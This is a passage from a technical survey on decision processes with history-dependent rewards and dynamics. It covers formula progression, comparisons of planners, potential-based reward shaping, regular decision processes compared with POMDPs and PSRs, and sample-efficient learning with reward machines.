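If C is true, the planner can determine the answer without testing t. The final policy tree has the same structure. It delivers if C is true, waits if G is true, and tests t only if both are false. The final value tree has five leaves, one for each state of the smallest expansion, although the planner never computed that expansion.

The planner can also drop memory that even the smallest expansion has to keep. Suppose each delivery attempt carries a penalty of 6. Delivering is then worth at most 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 in the first round, so the planner chooses to wait everywhere. The value tree doesn't change, so the calculation is finished, and the policy tree is a single leaf labelled "wait". The 1996 algorithm would still build five expanded states, because it analyses the problem before planning begins and has to record whatever could affect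 the reward under *any* policy. Bacchus and colleagues call this a static analysis, in contrast to the tree-based planner's dynamic analysis, which detects during planning that good policies avoid certain situations. In their example, an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five stages of an order, but bad weather makes any attempt too risky, so the planner can stop tracking when the order came while the weather is bad.

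Trees don't help if the optimal policy needs the memory. Suppose an agent earns a reward when q is true now and p was true n steps ago, and some action is likely to make q true at an unpredictable time within the next n steps. The agent may have to know at which of the last n stages p was true to decide when to take this action. Bacchus and colleagues warn that every decision tree for such a policy may be exponentially large in n.

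### Carrying a formula along during search

A different family of planners keeps individual states but builds only some of them. LAO* starts in the initial state with a partial policy. It estimates the value of states that have no action yet, expands some of them by one step, and improves the policy on the enlarged set. Labelled RTDP (real-time dynamic programming) instead simulates runs under the policy that currently looks best, and marks states whose values have converged. If the estimates never fall below the true values, these algorithms can find an optimal policy without building every state. They are also "anytime" algorithms, which can return a usable policy if interrupted.

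The earlier translations suit such planners badly. Computing the weaker formulas of 1996 requires repeated passes over all base states before the search can begin. Labels with all subformulas can be computed during the search, but they split states unnecessarily, as temporal variables do. Thiébaux and colleagues designed their logic with the symbol $, for "the agent receives the reward now", to avoid both problems. Each expanded state consists of a base state and the formula that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Progression updates this formula whenever the search takes a step:

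- $ becomes ⊤ if the agent receives the reward now, and ⊥ otherwise
- a basic proposition becomes ⊤ or ⊥, depending on the current state
- ○f becomes f
- f W g becomes g′ ∨ (f′ ∧ (f W g)), where f′ and g′ are the progressions of f and g
- □f becomes f′ ∧ □f

To determine whether the agent has earned the reward, the planner first progresses the formula with $ false. If the result is ⊥, withholding the reward would make the formula false whatever happens later, so the planner gives the reward and progresses the original formula again with $ true.

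For the coffee robot, write h for ¬G W (G ∧ $), which means that the next delivery comes with a reward. The whole reward formula is then f = □(C → ○h). On a trace with one request and two deliveries, progression gives:

| Stage | Base state | Formula on arrival | Progressed without a reward | Reward | Formula carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I | f | f | no | f |
| 1 | C | f | f ∧ h | no | f ∧ h |
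| 2 | I | f ∧ h | f ∧ h | no | f ∧ h |
| 3 | G | f ∧ h | ⊥ | yes | f |
| 4 | G | f | f | no | f |

At stage 3, ¬G is false, so h can hold only if G ∧ $ is true now. Without a reward h becomes ⊥, and with one it becomes ⊤ and disappears, leaving only f, which covers the next request. Whether the formula is f or f ∧ h encodes the robot's missing bit. The planner treats two expanded states as the same if they agree on the base state, the reward and the formula carried forward, so a full exploration produces the same five states as the 1996 algorithm.

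The planner never revises an earlier decision about a reward, so a badly formed formula such as ○G → $ can fail later. At first, the planner can satisfy the formula without giving a reward and carry ¬G forward. If the robot then delivers, the formula becomes ⊥ with or without a reward, and the planner shows the user the trace that caused the problem.

Progression also lets a designer prune the search with a control formula that doesn't mention $. The planner progresses this formula alongside the reward formulas and abandons any path on which it becomes ⊥. With □(p → ○q), for instance, the planner abandons any path where p holds in one state but q doesn't hold in the next.

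### Minimal as far as the search can see

Progression does not always produce the smallest expanded MDP, but Thiébaux and colleagues prove that its result satisfies a weaker condition, which they call blind minimality. Under this condition, two states with the same base state may stay separate if their rewards differ on some continuation, even one that the process cannot produce. A search that builds states one step at a time can't determine which distant continuations are feasible, so blind minimality is about the best it can achieve.

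The difference is small in the earlier example with the reward Q ∧ ⊖⊖P, in the process where nothing changes once P is true. Progression produces seven expanded states instead of six because it keeps track of whether a future Q would be rewarded, even though Q will never become true.

In other problems the difference is exponential. Suppose that a delivery k steps after a request earns a reward, but the robot can never deliver. After each request, progression records that a delivery k steps later would be rewarded. If requests can occur at any stage, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of these records. The smallest expansion adds no memory, because the reward can never be earned.

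The proof also assumes that the planner recognises equivalent formulas, which in general requires theorem proving. The implementation uses fast simplification rules instead, so it only approximates blind minimality. According to Thiébaux and colleagues, this seems to be enough in practice.

### Comparing the methods

Neither the 1996 paper nor the 1997 paper reported an implementation. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2012) made the first comparison in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, which first appeared in 2003. They built NMRDPP, a planner that runs all the methods under one interface. For temporal variables, it uses SPUDD, a structured planner that replaces trees with decision diagrams, which store identical branches only once.

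They tested four families of artificial problems with n propositions, all false at the start:

- In the first, each action makes one proposition true and all earlier ones false. This suits SPUDD particularly well.
- The second adds the requirement that all earlier propositions must already be true, like a binary counter carrying a digit. This is a worst case for SPUDD.
- The third has actions that try to switch single propositions on or off.
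- In the fourth, every action can lead to any of the 2ⁿ states.

They also generated random problems with varying amounts of structure and uncertainty. These two features slightly affected the running times but rarely changed which method was fastest. The reward mattered much more. For n from 1 to 12, the hand-built problems gave this ranking:

| The agent earns a reward when | Fastest | Slowest |
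|---|---|---|
| all n propositions are true for the first time | temporal variables, with a prior check of which states are reachable | 1996 algorithm, weaker formulas |
| the propositions have come true in a fixed order from the start | progression | temporal variables |
| for some i, pᵢ was true one step ago and pᵢ₊₁ is true now | temporal variables | progression |
| all n propositions were true n steps ago | temporal variables | 1996 algorithm, weaker formulas |

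Planning with temporal variables was nearly always fastest until the planner ran out of memory, which happened for larger n on the last reward. It did badly on fixed sequences of events because splitting the formula into subformulas loses the order of the events, and the planner then has to reconstruct that order. Progression instead handles the events one at a time.

The 1996 algorithm was often about ten times slower with all subformulas than with the weaker formulas, and Gretton and colleagues stopped reporting results for the slower version. Merging surplus states afterwards, in Phase III, did not help much because building them took most of the time. Phase III is therefore a poor substitute for the weaker formulas, although it could still merge the states that those formulas leave separate.

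How a designer writes the formula also affects planning time. "n steps ago, all n propositions were true" can be written with one chain of n "previously" operators in front of the whole conjunction, or with a separate chain in front of each proposition. The second version has n times as many temporal subformulas and slowed every method that uses PLTL. It also affected progression, but there the reason is that the planner has to go through the formula twice when it tests for a reward.

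### What each method fails to notice

The most informative experiments used rewards for reaching a goal g exactly n steps after a trigger c, written g ∧ ⊖ⁿc. If g is impossible, the methods that use PLTL do well, because a condition that is never true creates no differences between histories. Progression does badly for the reason given above. If c is impossible, the result is reversed. Under progression, the formula stays the same at every step, so the planner has nothing to track. The 1996 algorithm detects that nothing needs tracking only after its preprocessing, and the method that uses temporal variables cannot detect it without the extra reachability check.

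Gretton and colleagues then made both g and c possible but increasingly unattractive. In a problem with six propositions, they added a reward r for every stage where g was false, and raised r until the goal was no longer worth pursuing. At that point the running time with temporal variables dropped abruptly and stayed low, confirming that the planner had stopped tracking the trigger. When they instead rewarded stages where c was false, progression abruptly became faster because the search no longer explored paths that began with the trigger. The 1996 algorithm did not get faster in either case.

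They therefore recommend temporal variables if the goal is improbable or costly to reach. They recommend progression if the trigger is improbable or costly to reach, for long sequences, and for many formulas with identical rewards. These recommendations come from artificial problems run on a 2.6 GHz Pentium with 500 MB of memory, so the running times and the sizes at which memory ran out are only of historical interest. The reasons for the differences don't depend on the hardware, because each method searches for irrelevant history in a different place.

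### Elevators and a competition

Thiébaux and colleagues also tried an elevator problem with n floors and n passengers. In the simple version, the planner earns 50 the first time each passenger reaches the right floor. Temporal variables were fastest for small n but soon ran out of memory, and progression eventually became the fastest. This was partly because the PLTL labels keep a distinction that doesn't affect the reward. If Ann and Bob have both arrived, the labels still record who arrived last, although the planner earns the same 50 either way. Progression drops this distinction because it has no reward left to track for either passenger.

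LAO* used a crude estimate that valued an unexplored state at 50 for each passenger still to be served, discounted by one step. This helped it avoid floors where nobody wanted to get on or off. LAO* built far fewer states than value iteration on the full expansion, and it also took less time on larger problems.

The hard version added rewards of 2 for a non-stop journey, 5 for keeping a passenger with their supervisor, and 10 for travelling in only one direction. Progression was again fastest, this time mainly because it did not spend time on minimisation. Its expanded MDP was only slightly smaller than that of the 1996 algorithm. Each measurement comes from a single random problem, so small differences mean little. NMRDPP could handle only very small elevator problems, whereas a classical planner had already solved hard ones with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much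 slower computer. However, the classical version needed extra actions and complicated preconditions to monitor the special services, and the reward formulas removed the need for both.

NMRDPP also entered the 2004 probabilistic planning competition, where all rewards were Markovian. With control formulas, it reached the goal in every run of six problems about stacking blocks or delivering parcels. Without them, it could not solve any of the six. The parcel formulas allowed it to use only one plane, and one truck in each group of cities, so its solutions were no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The results support pruning the search by progression, but they provide no evidence about history-dependent rewards.

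### Rewarding progress through the automaton

By 2017 the leading planners for MDPs used heuristic search or Monte Carlo tree search. UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many possible futures from the current state and favours actions that have led to high rewards so far, while still trying the others occasionally. It builds only the states that its simulations visit, so a large expanded MDP is less of an obstacle than it was for value iteration. But if a reward depends on completing a long sequence and almost no simulation completes it, almost all simulations return zero and the planner can't distinguish a good first step from a bad one.

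In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues addressed this with reward shaping, a method for adding intermediate rewards. They translate each LTLf reward formula into a DFA and add its states to the planning model as extra variables. So that existing planners can solve the result, they split each original step into three: one for the action, one to update the automata and one to give the reward. This makes the horizon three times as long, and the discount factor becomes γ^(1/3) so that three small steps discount as much as one original step. A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead therefore gets only a third as far into the task.

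Shaping assigns a number φ(s), called a potential, to each expanded state s. The planner then adds

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from s to s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves optimal and near-optimal policies. The proof is a short calculation. Over T steps, the added rewards have a discounted total of

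(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. With an infinite horizon and bounded potentials, the first term on the right vanishes. Shaping then lowers the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, φ(s₀), so it can't change which policy is better or by how much. With a finite horizon, the potential has to be zero at the end, or at least the same in all final states. Otherwise the agent could profit from finishing in a state with a high potential.

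One of Camacho and colleagues' examples is taking medication, but only after lunch. Suppose that completing the task earns 100 once, that γ = 0.9, and that the potential is 50 after lunch until the patient takes the medication, and 0 otherwise. Lunch now brings an immediate 0.9 · 50 = 45. Every step of delay after lunch costs 50 − 45 = 5. Taking the medication brings 100 − 50 = 50. If the patient has lunch at the first step, waits at the second and takes the medication at the third, the discounted total is

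45 − 0.9 · 5 + 0.81 · 50 = 81

which is exactly what the original reward gives, 0.81 · 100. A patient who has lunch but never takes the medication first gains 45 and then loses 5 at every later step, which adds up to zero over an infinite horizon. A simple bonus of 45 for lunch would have left this patient with a profit for an unfinished task.

The automaton tracks how much of the task is complete, which the base state does not record, and the potential turns this progress into a reward that appears even in short simulations. Camacho and colleagues added non-Markovian rewards to problems from the International Probabilistic Planning Competition and report that existing planners performed significantly better with the shaped automata.

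The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but a planner can still run out of time before it finds a good one. If the potential depends only on how many automaton transitions are still needed, and one of them is practically impossible in the current state, the shaped reward draws short simulations towards a task that the agent can't finish. An informative potential must reflect how hard each remaining step is in the process itself, which a DFA built from the formula alone does not record.

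## Regular decision processes: when the dynamics also depend on history

In an NMRDP, only the reward depends on the trace. The decision trees that Bacchus and colleagues used in 1997 could also make an action's effects depend on the trace. In 2019, Brafman and De Giacomo treated such processes as a separate model and studied what they can represent and how hard they are to solve.

### Transitions with conditions on the past

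Each state of the model assigns true or false to a set P of propositions, some of which record the last action. *Regular Decision Processes* describes the transitions with finitely many quadruples

(φ, a, P′, π)

where φ is an LDLf formula, a is an action, P′ is the set of propositions that a can change when φ is true of the trace so far, and π is a joint distribution over their new values. When the agent takes action a, the process looks for a quadruple for a whose formula is true. It draws new values for the propositions in P′ from π and leaves all others as they were, apart from those that record the action. The formulas for any one action must be mutually exclusive, so at most one quadruple applies. If none applies, the action is impossible. Rewards are pairs (φ, r), which work exactly like LDLf reward formulas in an NMRDP.

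The 2024 journal version of *Regular Decision Processes* uses the name RDP for any process whose dependence on the past is regular, and calls one specified by formulas a *factored* RDP. The distinction is useful because an automaton can also describe the same process, and the difficulty of planning depends heavily on which description the planner starts from.

### An icy road

Brafman and De Giacomo illustrate the definition with a drive from A to B. Two formulas describe the road:

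wet = ⟨true∗; Rain; (¬(Tmp > 5))∗⟩end

icy = ⟨true∗; Rain; Tmp < 0; (¬(Tmp > 2))∗⟩end

The first is true if it has rained and the temperature has not been above 5°C since. The second is true if rain was followed by frost and the temperature has not been above 2°C since then. An icy road also satisfies "wet", so the two quadruples use the conditions "icy" and "wet ∧ ¬icy" to keep them exclusive. Both also require the car to be at A and undamaged, and in both the action can change only whether the car is at A, at B, or damaged:

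| Result of driving | Icy | Wet but not icy |
|---|---|---|
| at B, undamaged | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| at B, damaged | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| at neither A nor B, damaged | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose that the driver waits at A for a few days, and that it rains only on day 0:

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6° | −4° | 1° | 4° | 8° |
| "wet" | true | true | true | true | false |
| "icy" | false | true | true | false | false |
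| Risk of damage | 2% | 20% | 20% | 2% | undefined |

On day 2 there is no rain and the temperature is 1°. If it had not rained on day 0, both formulas would be false on day 2 despite the same weather, so the current state doesn't determine the effect of driving.

On day 4 neither quadruple applies. Taken literally, the example makes driving on a dry road impossible, so it needs a third quadruple with the condition ¬wet. Abadi and Brafman (2020), in *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes*, require the formulas for each action to be exhaustive as well as exclusive, which rules out such gaps. The "icy" formula also requires frost at the step right after the rain. If the temperature is 1° on the day after the rain and −4° on the next, the road counts as wet but not icy. Putting (¬(Tmp > 5))∗ between "Rain" and "Tmp < 0" corrects this.

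### The automaton form

Papers on learning usually describe RDPs without formulas. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, define an RDP as a tuple (Q, q₀, δ, e):

- Q is a finite set of automaton states, and q₀ is the first of them
- δ(q, a, o) is the next automaton state after action a and observation o
- e(q, a) is a probability distribution over the next observation

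The observations take the place of base states. Only the observation is random, and once it is known, δ fixes the next automaton state, so the history determines the automaton state. The agent can't see this state, but it can compute it if it knows δ. Given the actions a₁, …, a_T, the probability of the observations o₁, …, o_T is the product of e(qₜ₋₁, aₜ)(oₜ) over all T steps.

For the road as originally specified, four automaton states are enough. On days without rain they change as follows:

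| Automaton state | Below 0° | 0° to 2° | Above 2°, up to 5° | Above 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| just rained | icy | wet | wet | dry |
| wet | wet | wet | wet | dry |
| icy | icy | icy | wet | dry |

Rain leads to "just rained", except that an icy road stays icy at 2° or below, and a "just rained" road turns icy below 0°. Driving is equally risky in "just rained" and "wet", but the automaton has to separate them because the next frost affects them differently.

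The reward can be part of the observation. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the observation and the reward separate distributions that depend on the automaton state q and the action a, so the two are independent given q and a. This doesn't quite fit the coffee robot, which receives a reward of 10 only if its next observation is G. That reward would have to come one step late.

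Abadi and Brafman use a Mealy machine that reads the current state and action and outputs a distribution over the next state together with a reward. Their example is a slot machine with two arms. At first, arm 0 wins with probability 0.9 and arm 1 with probability 0.2, and the two probabilities swap after every win. The machine only has to track whether the number of wins is even or odd:

| Automaton state | Arm 0 wins | Arm 1 wins | After a win | After a loss |
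|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.9 | 0.2 | odd | even |
| odd | 0.2 | 0.9 | even | odd |

A player who always pulls the same arm spends 0.9/1.1 ≈ 82% of the time in the state where that arm is the bad one, and wins about 33% of pulls in the long run. A player who chooses at random wins 55%, and one who tracks the automaton state wins 90%.

The paper also gives the condition "even" as a regular expression, (loss∗; win; loss∗; win; loss∗)∗. Every repetition of the bracketed part contains two wins, so the expression doesn't match a trace of only losses. Until the first win, the formulas therefore assign the two probabilities to the wrong arms, while the machine assigns them correctly. The expression loss∗; (win; loss∗; win; loss∗)∗ corrects the error.

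Abadi and Brafman show how to convert between the two forms. To turn formulas into a machine, we build a DFA for each formula and run them all in parallel. For each action, exactly one transition formula is true at any time, and the machine outputs the distribution in that formula's quadruple. In the other direction, the traces that lead to a given automaton state form a regular language, so some LDLf formula describes them and can serve as the condition of a quadruple.

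### Compiling to an MDP

A planner can solve an RDP by turning it into an expanded MDP. *Regular Decision Processes* extends the automaton product for NMRDPs so that the automata determine the transition probabilities as well as the reward. An expanded state (s, q₁, …, qₙ) contains the base state s and the current state of one automaton for each transition and reward formula. When the agent takes action a, the planner finds the transition formula for a whose automaton is in an accepting state. That formula's quadruple gives the probability of each next base state s′, and every automaton then moves by reading s′.

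Expanding the RDP into an MDP loses no information, which can be shown by comparing their trees of possible traces. The root of the RDP's tree is the first state. Each node is a trace, with a branch for each pair of an action and a next state it can lead to, labelled with the probability and the reward. Deleting the automaton states from the nodes of the expanded MDP's tree gives the RDP's tree.

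The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. The two roots match. Suppose a trace of the RDP matches a trace of the expanded MDP. The automata are deterministic, so the trace determines their states, and each automaton accepts exactly when its formula is true. The same quadruple therefore applies in both models and gives the same next states with the same probabilities. The same reward formulas are true after each next state, so the rewards agree and the branches match. Any policy for one model has a counterpart of equal value in the other, and an optimal policy carries over as it does for an NMRDP.

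The planner doesn't have to construct the full product. Abadi and Brafman run UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search method, on pairs of a base state and a machine state. The search keeps only the current pair, samples the next base state from the machine's output and updates the machine state.

### Doubly exponential time and regular policies

Brafman and De Giacomo proved in 2019 that an optimal policy for an RDP given by formulas can be computed in doubly exponential time, and that finding a policy with a value of at least c is 2EXPTIME-hard. The upper bound follows from the construction. A formula's DFA can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, so n formulas of length ℓ can produce about 2^(n·2^ℓ) combinations of automaton states, which is still doubly exponential. Solving the resulting MDP takes time polynomial in its size.

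The lower bound proof starts from a problem known to be hard, planning to satisfy an LTLf goal when actions have several possible outcomes. The agent earns a reward for achieving the goal and then moves to a state that it can't leave. The short proof sketch doesn't explain how the threshold c accounts for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to reach the goal at stage 20 is worth about 0.12, while one that reaches it at stage 1 with probability 0.5 is worth 0.45. Using a penalty instead avoids this difficulty. If the only reward is −1 for violating an LTLf condition, a policy is worth at least 0 exactly when it never violates the condition, whatever the discount factor. Deciding whether such a policy exists is also 2EXPTIME-hard.

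This hardness comes from how much a short formula can express. If the designer supplies the automaton instead, the expanded MDP has at most |S|·|Q| states, and solving it takes polynomial time. The road automaton, for example, multiplies the number of base states by no more than four. Brafman and De Giacomo likewise expect RDPs with bounded-length formulas to be much easier, although such formulas can still refer to events arbitrarily far back.

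In any NMDP with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and discounting, choosing a maximising action in the Bellman equation over histories gives an optimal policy, but that policy may have no finite description. An RDP always has an optimal policy that is regular, meaning that it consists of finitely many pairs of an LDLf formula and an action, with exactly one formula true after each trace on which the agent can still act. To construct it, we solve the expanded MDP produced by the compilation and collect, for each action, the expanded states where the solution chooses that action. The traces that lead to these states form a regular language, and an LDLf formula for that language is the condition for taking the action. Deb and colleagues define a regular policy more narrowly, as one that takes the same action, or the same distribution over actions, after any two histories with the same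 automaton state. An RDP also has an optimal policy that is regular in this sense.

For the winter driver, suppose that arriving at B earns 10, damage costs 50, a dry road is perfectly safe and the discount factor is 0.8. The reward pairs are (⟨true∗; drive ∧ B⟩end, 10) and (⟨true∗; drive ∧ d⟩end, −50), where "drive" records the last action and d means "damaged". Driving on an icy road has an expected reward of 0.9 · 10 − 0.2 · 50 = −1, so it is better to wait, which costs nothing. On a wet road the expected reward is 0.99 · 10 − 0.02 · 50 = 8.9. Waiting one more day for a dry road reduces the 10 to 8, so the driver should leave at once. While the car is at A and undamaged, the optimal policy is therefore

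(icy, wait), (¬icy, drive)

Abadi and Brafman consider it an advantage that such policies give people clear guidelines based on what they can observe. This is true of the winter driver's policy, but not of every regular policy. A regular expression can be exponentially longer than the DFA it describes, and people are unlikely to understand one extracted from a large automaton.

### Fixed windows of memory

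*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) compares decision processes by what an agent must retain from a history to predict what comes next. In an MDP this is the last observation, in an RDP the automaton state, and in a POMDP the belief.

A k-order MDP, in which the next state depends on the last k states, lies between the first two. Every k-order MDP is an RDP, because a finite automaton can store the last k states, although it may need |S|ᵏ automaton states. The slot machine is an RDP but not a k-order MDP for any k, because any record of the last k pulls can follow either an even or an odd number of wins and so doesn't determine the next probabilities. The best policy, however, needs to remember only the last pull and its outcome. A player who starts with arm 0, switches after every win and stays after every loss always pulls the better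 arm.

Deb and colleagues give a second example, the T-maze. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation shows whether the goal lies above or below the junction at the far end. The observations in the corridor are random and carry no information. In their version, an episode in a corridor of length N ends after N + 2 steps, so a k-order MDP can model the maze if its window is as long as the episode. Their claim that no k-order MDP can do so holds if the agent may linger in the corridor, or if one value of k must work for corridors of every length. The drawback of the window is its size, because n steps in the corridor can produce 2ⁿ strings of observations for each position of the goal. Their automaton tracks the agent's position, the time and the side of the goal, and needs 313 states for a corridor of length 10.

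*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes RDPs as no more expressive than finite MDPs, whereas Brafman and De Giacomo describe them as strictly more expressive than MDPs and k-order MDPs. Both are right, because RDPs are more expressive only if the set of states is fixed in advance, for example by a robot's sensors. A modeller who can add states can write any RDP as an MDP, though possibly a much larger one.

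Hahn and colleagues extend the model so that transitions and rewards may also depend on promises that the agent makes about its own later behaviour. For instance, a robot that enters the contaminated part of a laboratory promises not to enter the clean part until it has visited a decontamination station. An agent that breaks a promise gets the worst possible payoff, whatever rewards it has collected. Computing near-optimal policies is 2EXPTIME-hard when the promises are written in LTL.

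### Hidden states that the history reveals

We can rewrite every RDP as a POMDP with the same observations, in which the hidden variables are the states of the automata. Conversely, Brafman and De Giacomo show that if every hidden variable in a POMDP is a regular function of the observations so far, there is an equivalent RDP. Deb and colleagues describe these as the POMDPs with "sharp beliefs", in which an agent that knows the model is always certain of the hidden state.

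A POMDP with finitely many hidden states has an equivalent RDP if the agent is always certain of the hidden state. Regularity doesn't need a separate check, because the current hidden state, the action and the observation then determine the next hidden state, so the hidden states form a finite automaton. This certainty isn't necessary, however. If a POMDP contains a hidden coin that never influences anything, the agent's belief about it stays at one half forever, but an RDP can leave the coin out. More generally, an equivalent RDP exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many different beliefs.

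Brafman and De Giacomo thought it likely, but did not prove, that some POMDPs have no equivalent RDP. The office robot's mail sensor settles the question. It reports mail with probability 0.92 if there is some and 0.05 if there is none. Suppose that the robot initially considers both equally likely, and that no mail arrives or leaves while it takes readings. The probability that the next reading is positive is then

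- 0.485 before the first reading
- about 0.875 after one positive reading
- about 0.917 after two positive readings

With each consecutive positive reading, the probability rises towards 0.92 but never reaches it, so it takes infinitely many values. An RDP has finitely many automaton states and actions, so it has only finitely many distributions over the next observation and can't match the sensor exactly.

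Brafman and De Giacomo report that RDPs and POMDPs no longer differ in expressive power in their nondeterministic versions, which specify which outcomes are possible but not their probabilities. In a nondeterministic POMDP, a belief is the set of states that are still possible, so a finite set of states allows only finitely many beliefs.

### Approximating any discounted POMDP

*Regular Decision Processes* also proves that for every discounted POMDP and every ε > 0, there is an RDP whose optimal policy is within ε of optimal for the POMDP. The proof ignores rewards beyond a finite horizon, which discounting makes negligible, and builds an automaton with a separate state for each history up to that horizon.

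The theorem puts no bound on the size of the RDP, and the RDP in the proof is far too large to use. A discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1 require a cut-off of 44 stages, which gives about 4⁴⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ histories with two actions and two observations. The proof also uses nothing specific to POMDPs or RDPs. It works for any NMDP with bounded, discounted rewards, and a k-order MDP with k = 44 would work as well as the RDP. The theorem is therefore not evidence that RDPs are a good way to approximate POMDPs in practice.

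Whether a small RDP exists depends on how many histories lead to the same belief, or nearly the same one. The mail sensor can produce 2⁴³ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹² different strings of 43 readings, but the order of the readings doesn't matter, so the robot can have only 44 different beliefs after them. An automaton that counts the positive and negative readings needs 990 states for the first 44 stages. A more useful theorem would bound the size of the RDP by some property of the POMDP, such as how quickly it forgets its past. Brafman and De Giacomo list bounding the size as an important problem for future work.

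### What the restriction buys

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999) that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP and every number c, whether some policy has a value greater than c. The result holds with or without discounting, and they derived it from a similar result about probabilistic finite automata.

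With discounting, the undecidability result is compatible with the approximation theorem. Cutting the process off later and later gives the optimal value to any desired accuracy, so if the optimal value differs from c, we eventually find out whether it is higher or lower. If the two are equal, no approximation can confirm it, and the undecidability result implies that no algorithm can recognise all such cases. For an RDP the question is decidable because the expanded MDP is finite and can be solved exactly.

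Finite-horizon POMDP planning is decidable but still hard. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) cites a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that exact planning is PSPACE-hard even if the observations are deterministic. Whether RDPs are easier depends on how the models are described. Brafman and De Giacomo estimate that planning for a finite-horizon POMDP written with propositions takes exponential space. Any problem solvable in exponential space is also solvable in doubly exponential time, so on these bounds an RDP given by formulas is no easier, although the bound for RDPs also covers infinite horizons. When both models are listed state by state, RDPs are clearly easier, since planning for them takes polynomial time.

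### Predictive state representations

Like RDPs, predictive state representations (PSRs) avoid hidden variables. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed them in 2001. In a PSR, the agent's memory consists of predictions about what it will observe. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability after a history is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A linear PSR stores the probabilities of a few core tests and computes the probability of any other test as a weighted sum of them. Brafman and De Giacomo note that a linear PSR can represent any POMDP, using no more core tests than the POMDP has hidden states.

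The mail sensor again shows the difference. A PSR needs just one changing number for it, the probability x that the next reading is positive. Writing the probability of two positive readings in a row in terms of x gives exact updates:

after a positive reading, x becomes 0.97 − 0.046/x

after a negative reading, x becomes (0.046 + 0.03x)/(1 − x)

Here 0.97 is 0.92 + 0.05, and 0.046 is 0.92 · 0.05. Starting from x = 0.485, two positive readings raise x to 0.875 and then 0.917, as before. The updates depend only on the readings, not on whether there is actually mail.

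A PSR can do this because its memory is a list of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, whereas an RDP's memory is one of finitely many automaton states. For the same reason, a PSR does not in general reduce to a finite MDP. Any POMDP can be translated into a linear PSR in polynomial time, so planning with PSRs is at least as hard as planning with POMDPs.

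## Learning when only the reward depends on history

Unlike the planners described so far, a learning agent may know neither the transition probabilities nor the reward formulas. When transitions are Markovian, the difficulty of learning depends mostly on whether the agent can see the current state of the automaton that determines the reward. If it can, the problem is an ordinary MDP with extra structure, and there are finite bounds on how much experience the agent needs. If it can't, it has to infer the automaton from the rewards, and the main methods for doing so guarantee success only in the limit.

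### Reward machines

Work on learning usually describes the reward with a reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a Mealy machine that reads labels instead of base states and outputs rewards. A labelling function maps each step of the process to the events that occur in it, such as "coffee requested". The coffee robot's two-state machine needs only the labels C and G.

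Labels keep the machine small. In an office with 100 cells, the machine needs to change state only when the robot reaches one of the few cells where something happens.

If the agent sees the machine state, it can run any standard learning algorithm on the product, the ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of a base state and a machine state. But the algorithm treats each pair as a separate state, so it learns the effect of every action again for each machine state, even though the floor is equally slippery whether or not a request is outstanding.

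### Learning each transition once

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, remove this repetition. They start from the product's transition probabilities, which split into two factors:

Pr(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(q′ | q, s′)

The first factor doesn't depend on q, so the agent can estimate it from all its visits to s, whatever the machine state was. The second factor doesn't depend on a or s.

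Their algorithm, QR-Max, adapts R-Max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-Max assumes that any action it has tried too few times in a state leads to the highest possible value. This optimism draws the agent towards whatever it doesn't know yet. QR-Max works as follows:

1. Set the value of every triple (s, q, a) to Rmax/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn if Rmax is the largest reward.
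2. Take the action with the highest value, and observe s′, q′ and the reward.
3. Count s′ as an outcome of (s, a) until that pair has t_E visits. Separately, count q′ and the machine's reward as outcomes of (q, s′) until that pair has t_Q visits.
4. When a pair reaches its threshold, run value iteration again. Update the value of (s, q, a) only if (s, a) has reached its threshold and so has (q, s′) for every s′ observed after it. Leave all other values at the maximum.

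If the machine is deterministic, one observation of (q, s′) reveals everything about it, so t_Q = 1.

The PAC guarantee here limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is not ε-optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number is at most of order

(H · U / p) · log(U/δ), where U = |S||A|t_E + |S||Q|t_Q

H is the number of steps after which discounting makes rewards negligible, and p = ε(1 − γ)/(2Rmax). If the policy is not ε-optimal, the agent must reach something unknown within H steps with probability at least p, since otherwise its model would be accurate enough to plan with. It can make at most U such discoveries before everything is known. For R-Max on the product, |S||Q||A|m replaces U, where m is R-Max's threshold.

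Suppose there are 100 base states, 10 automaton states and 4 actions, and both algorithms need 39 visits per state-action pair. R-Max on the product needs up to 100 · 10 · 4 · 39 = 156,000 observations. QR-Max needs 100 · 4 · 39 = 15,600 for the environment and 100 · 10 = 1,000 for the machine. Its total is 16,600, about a ninth as many.

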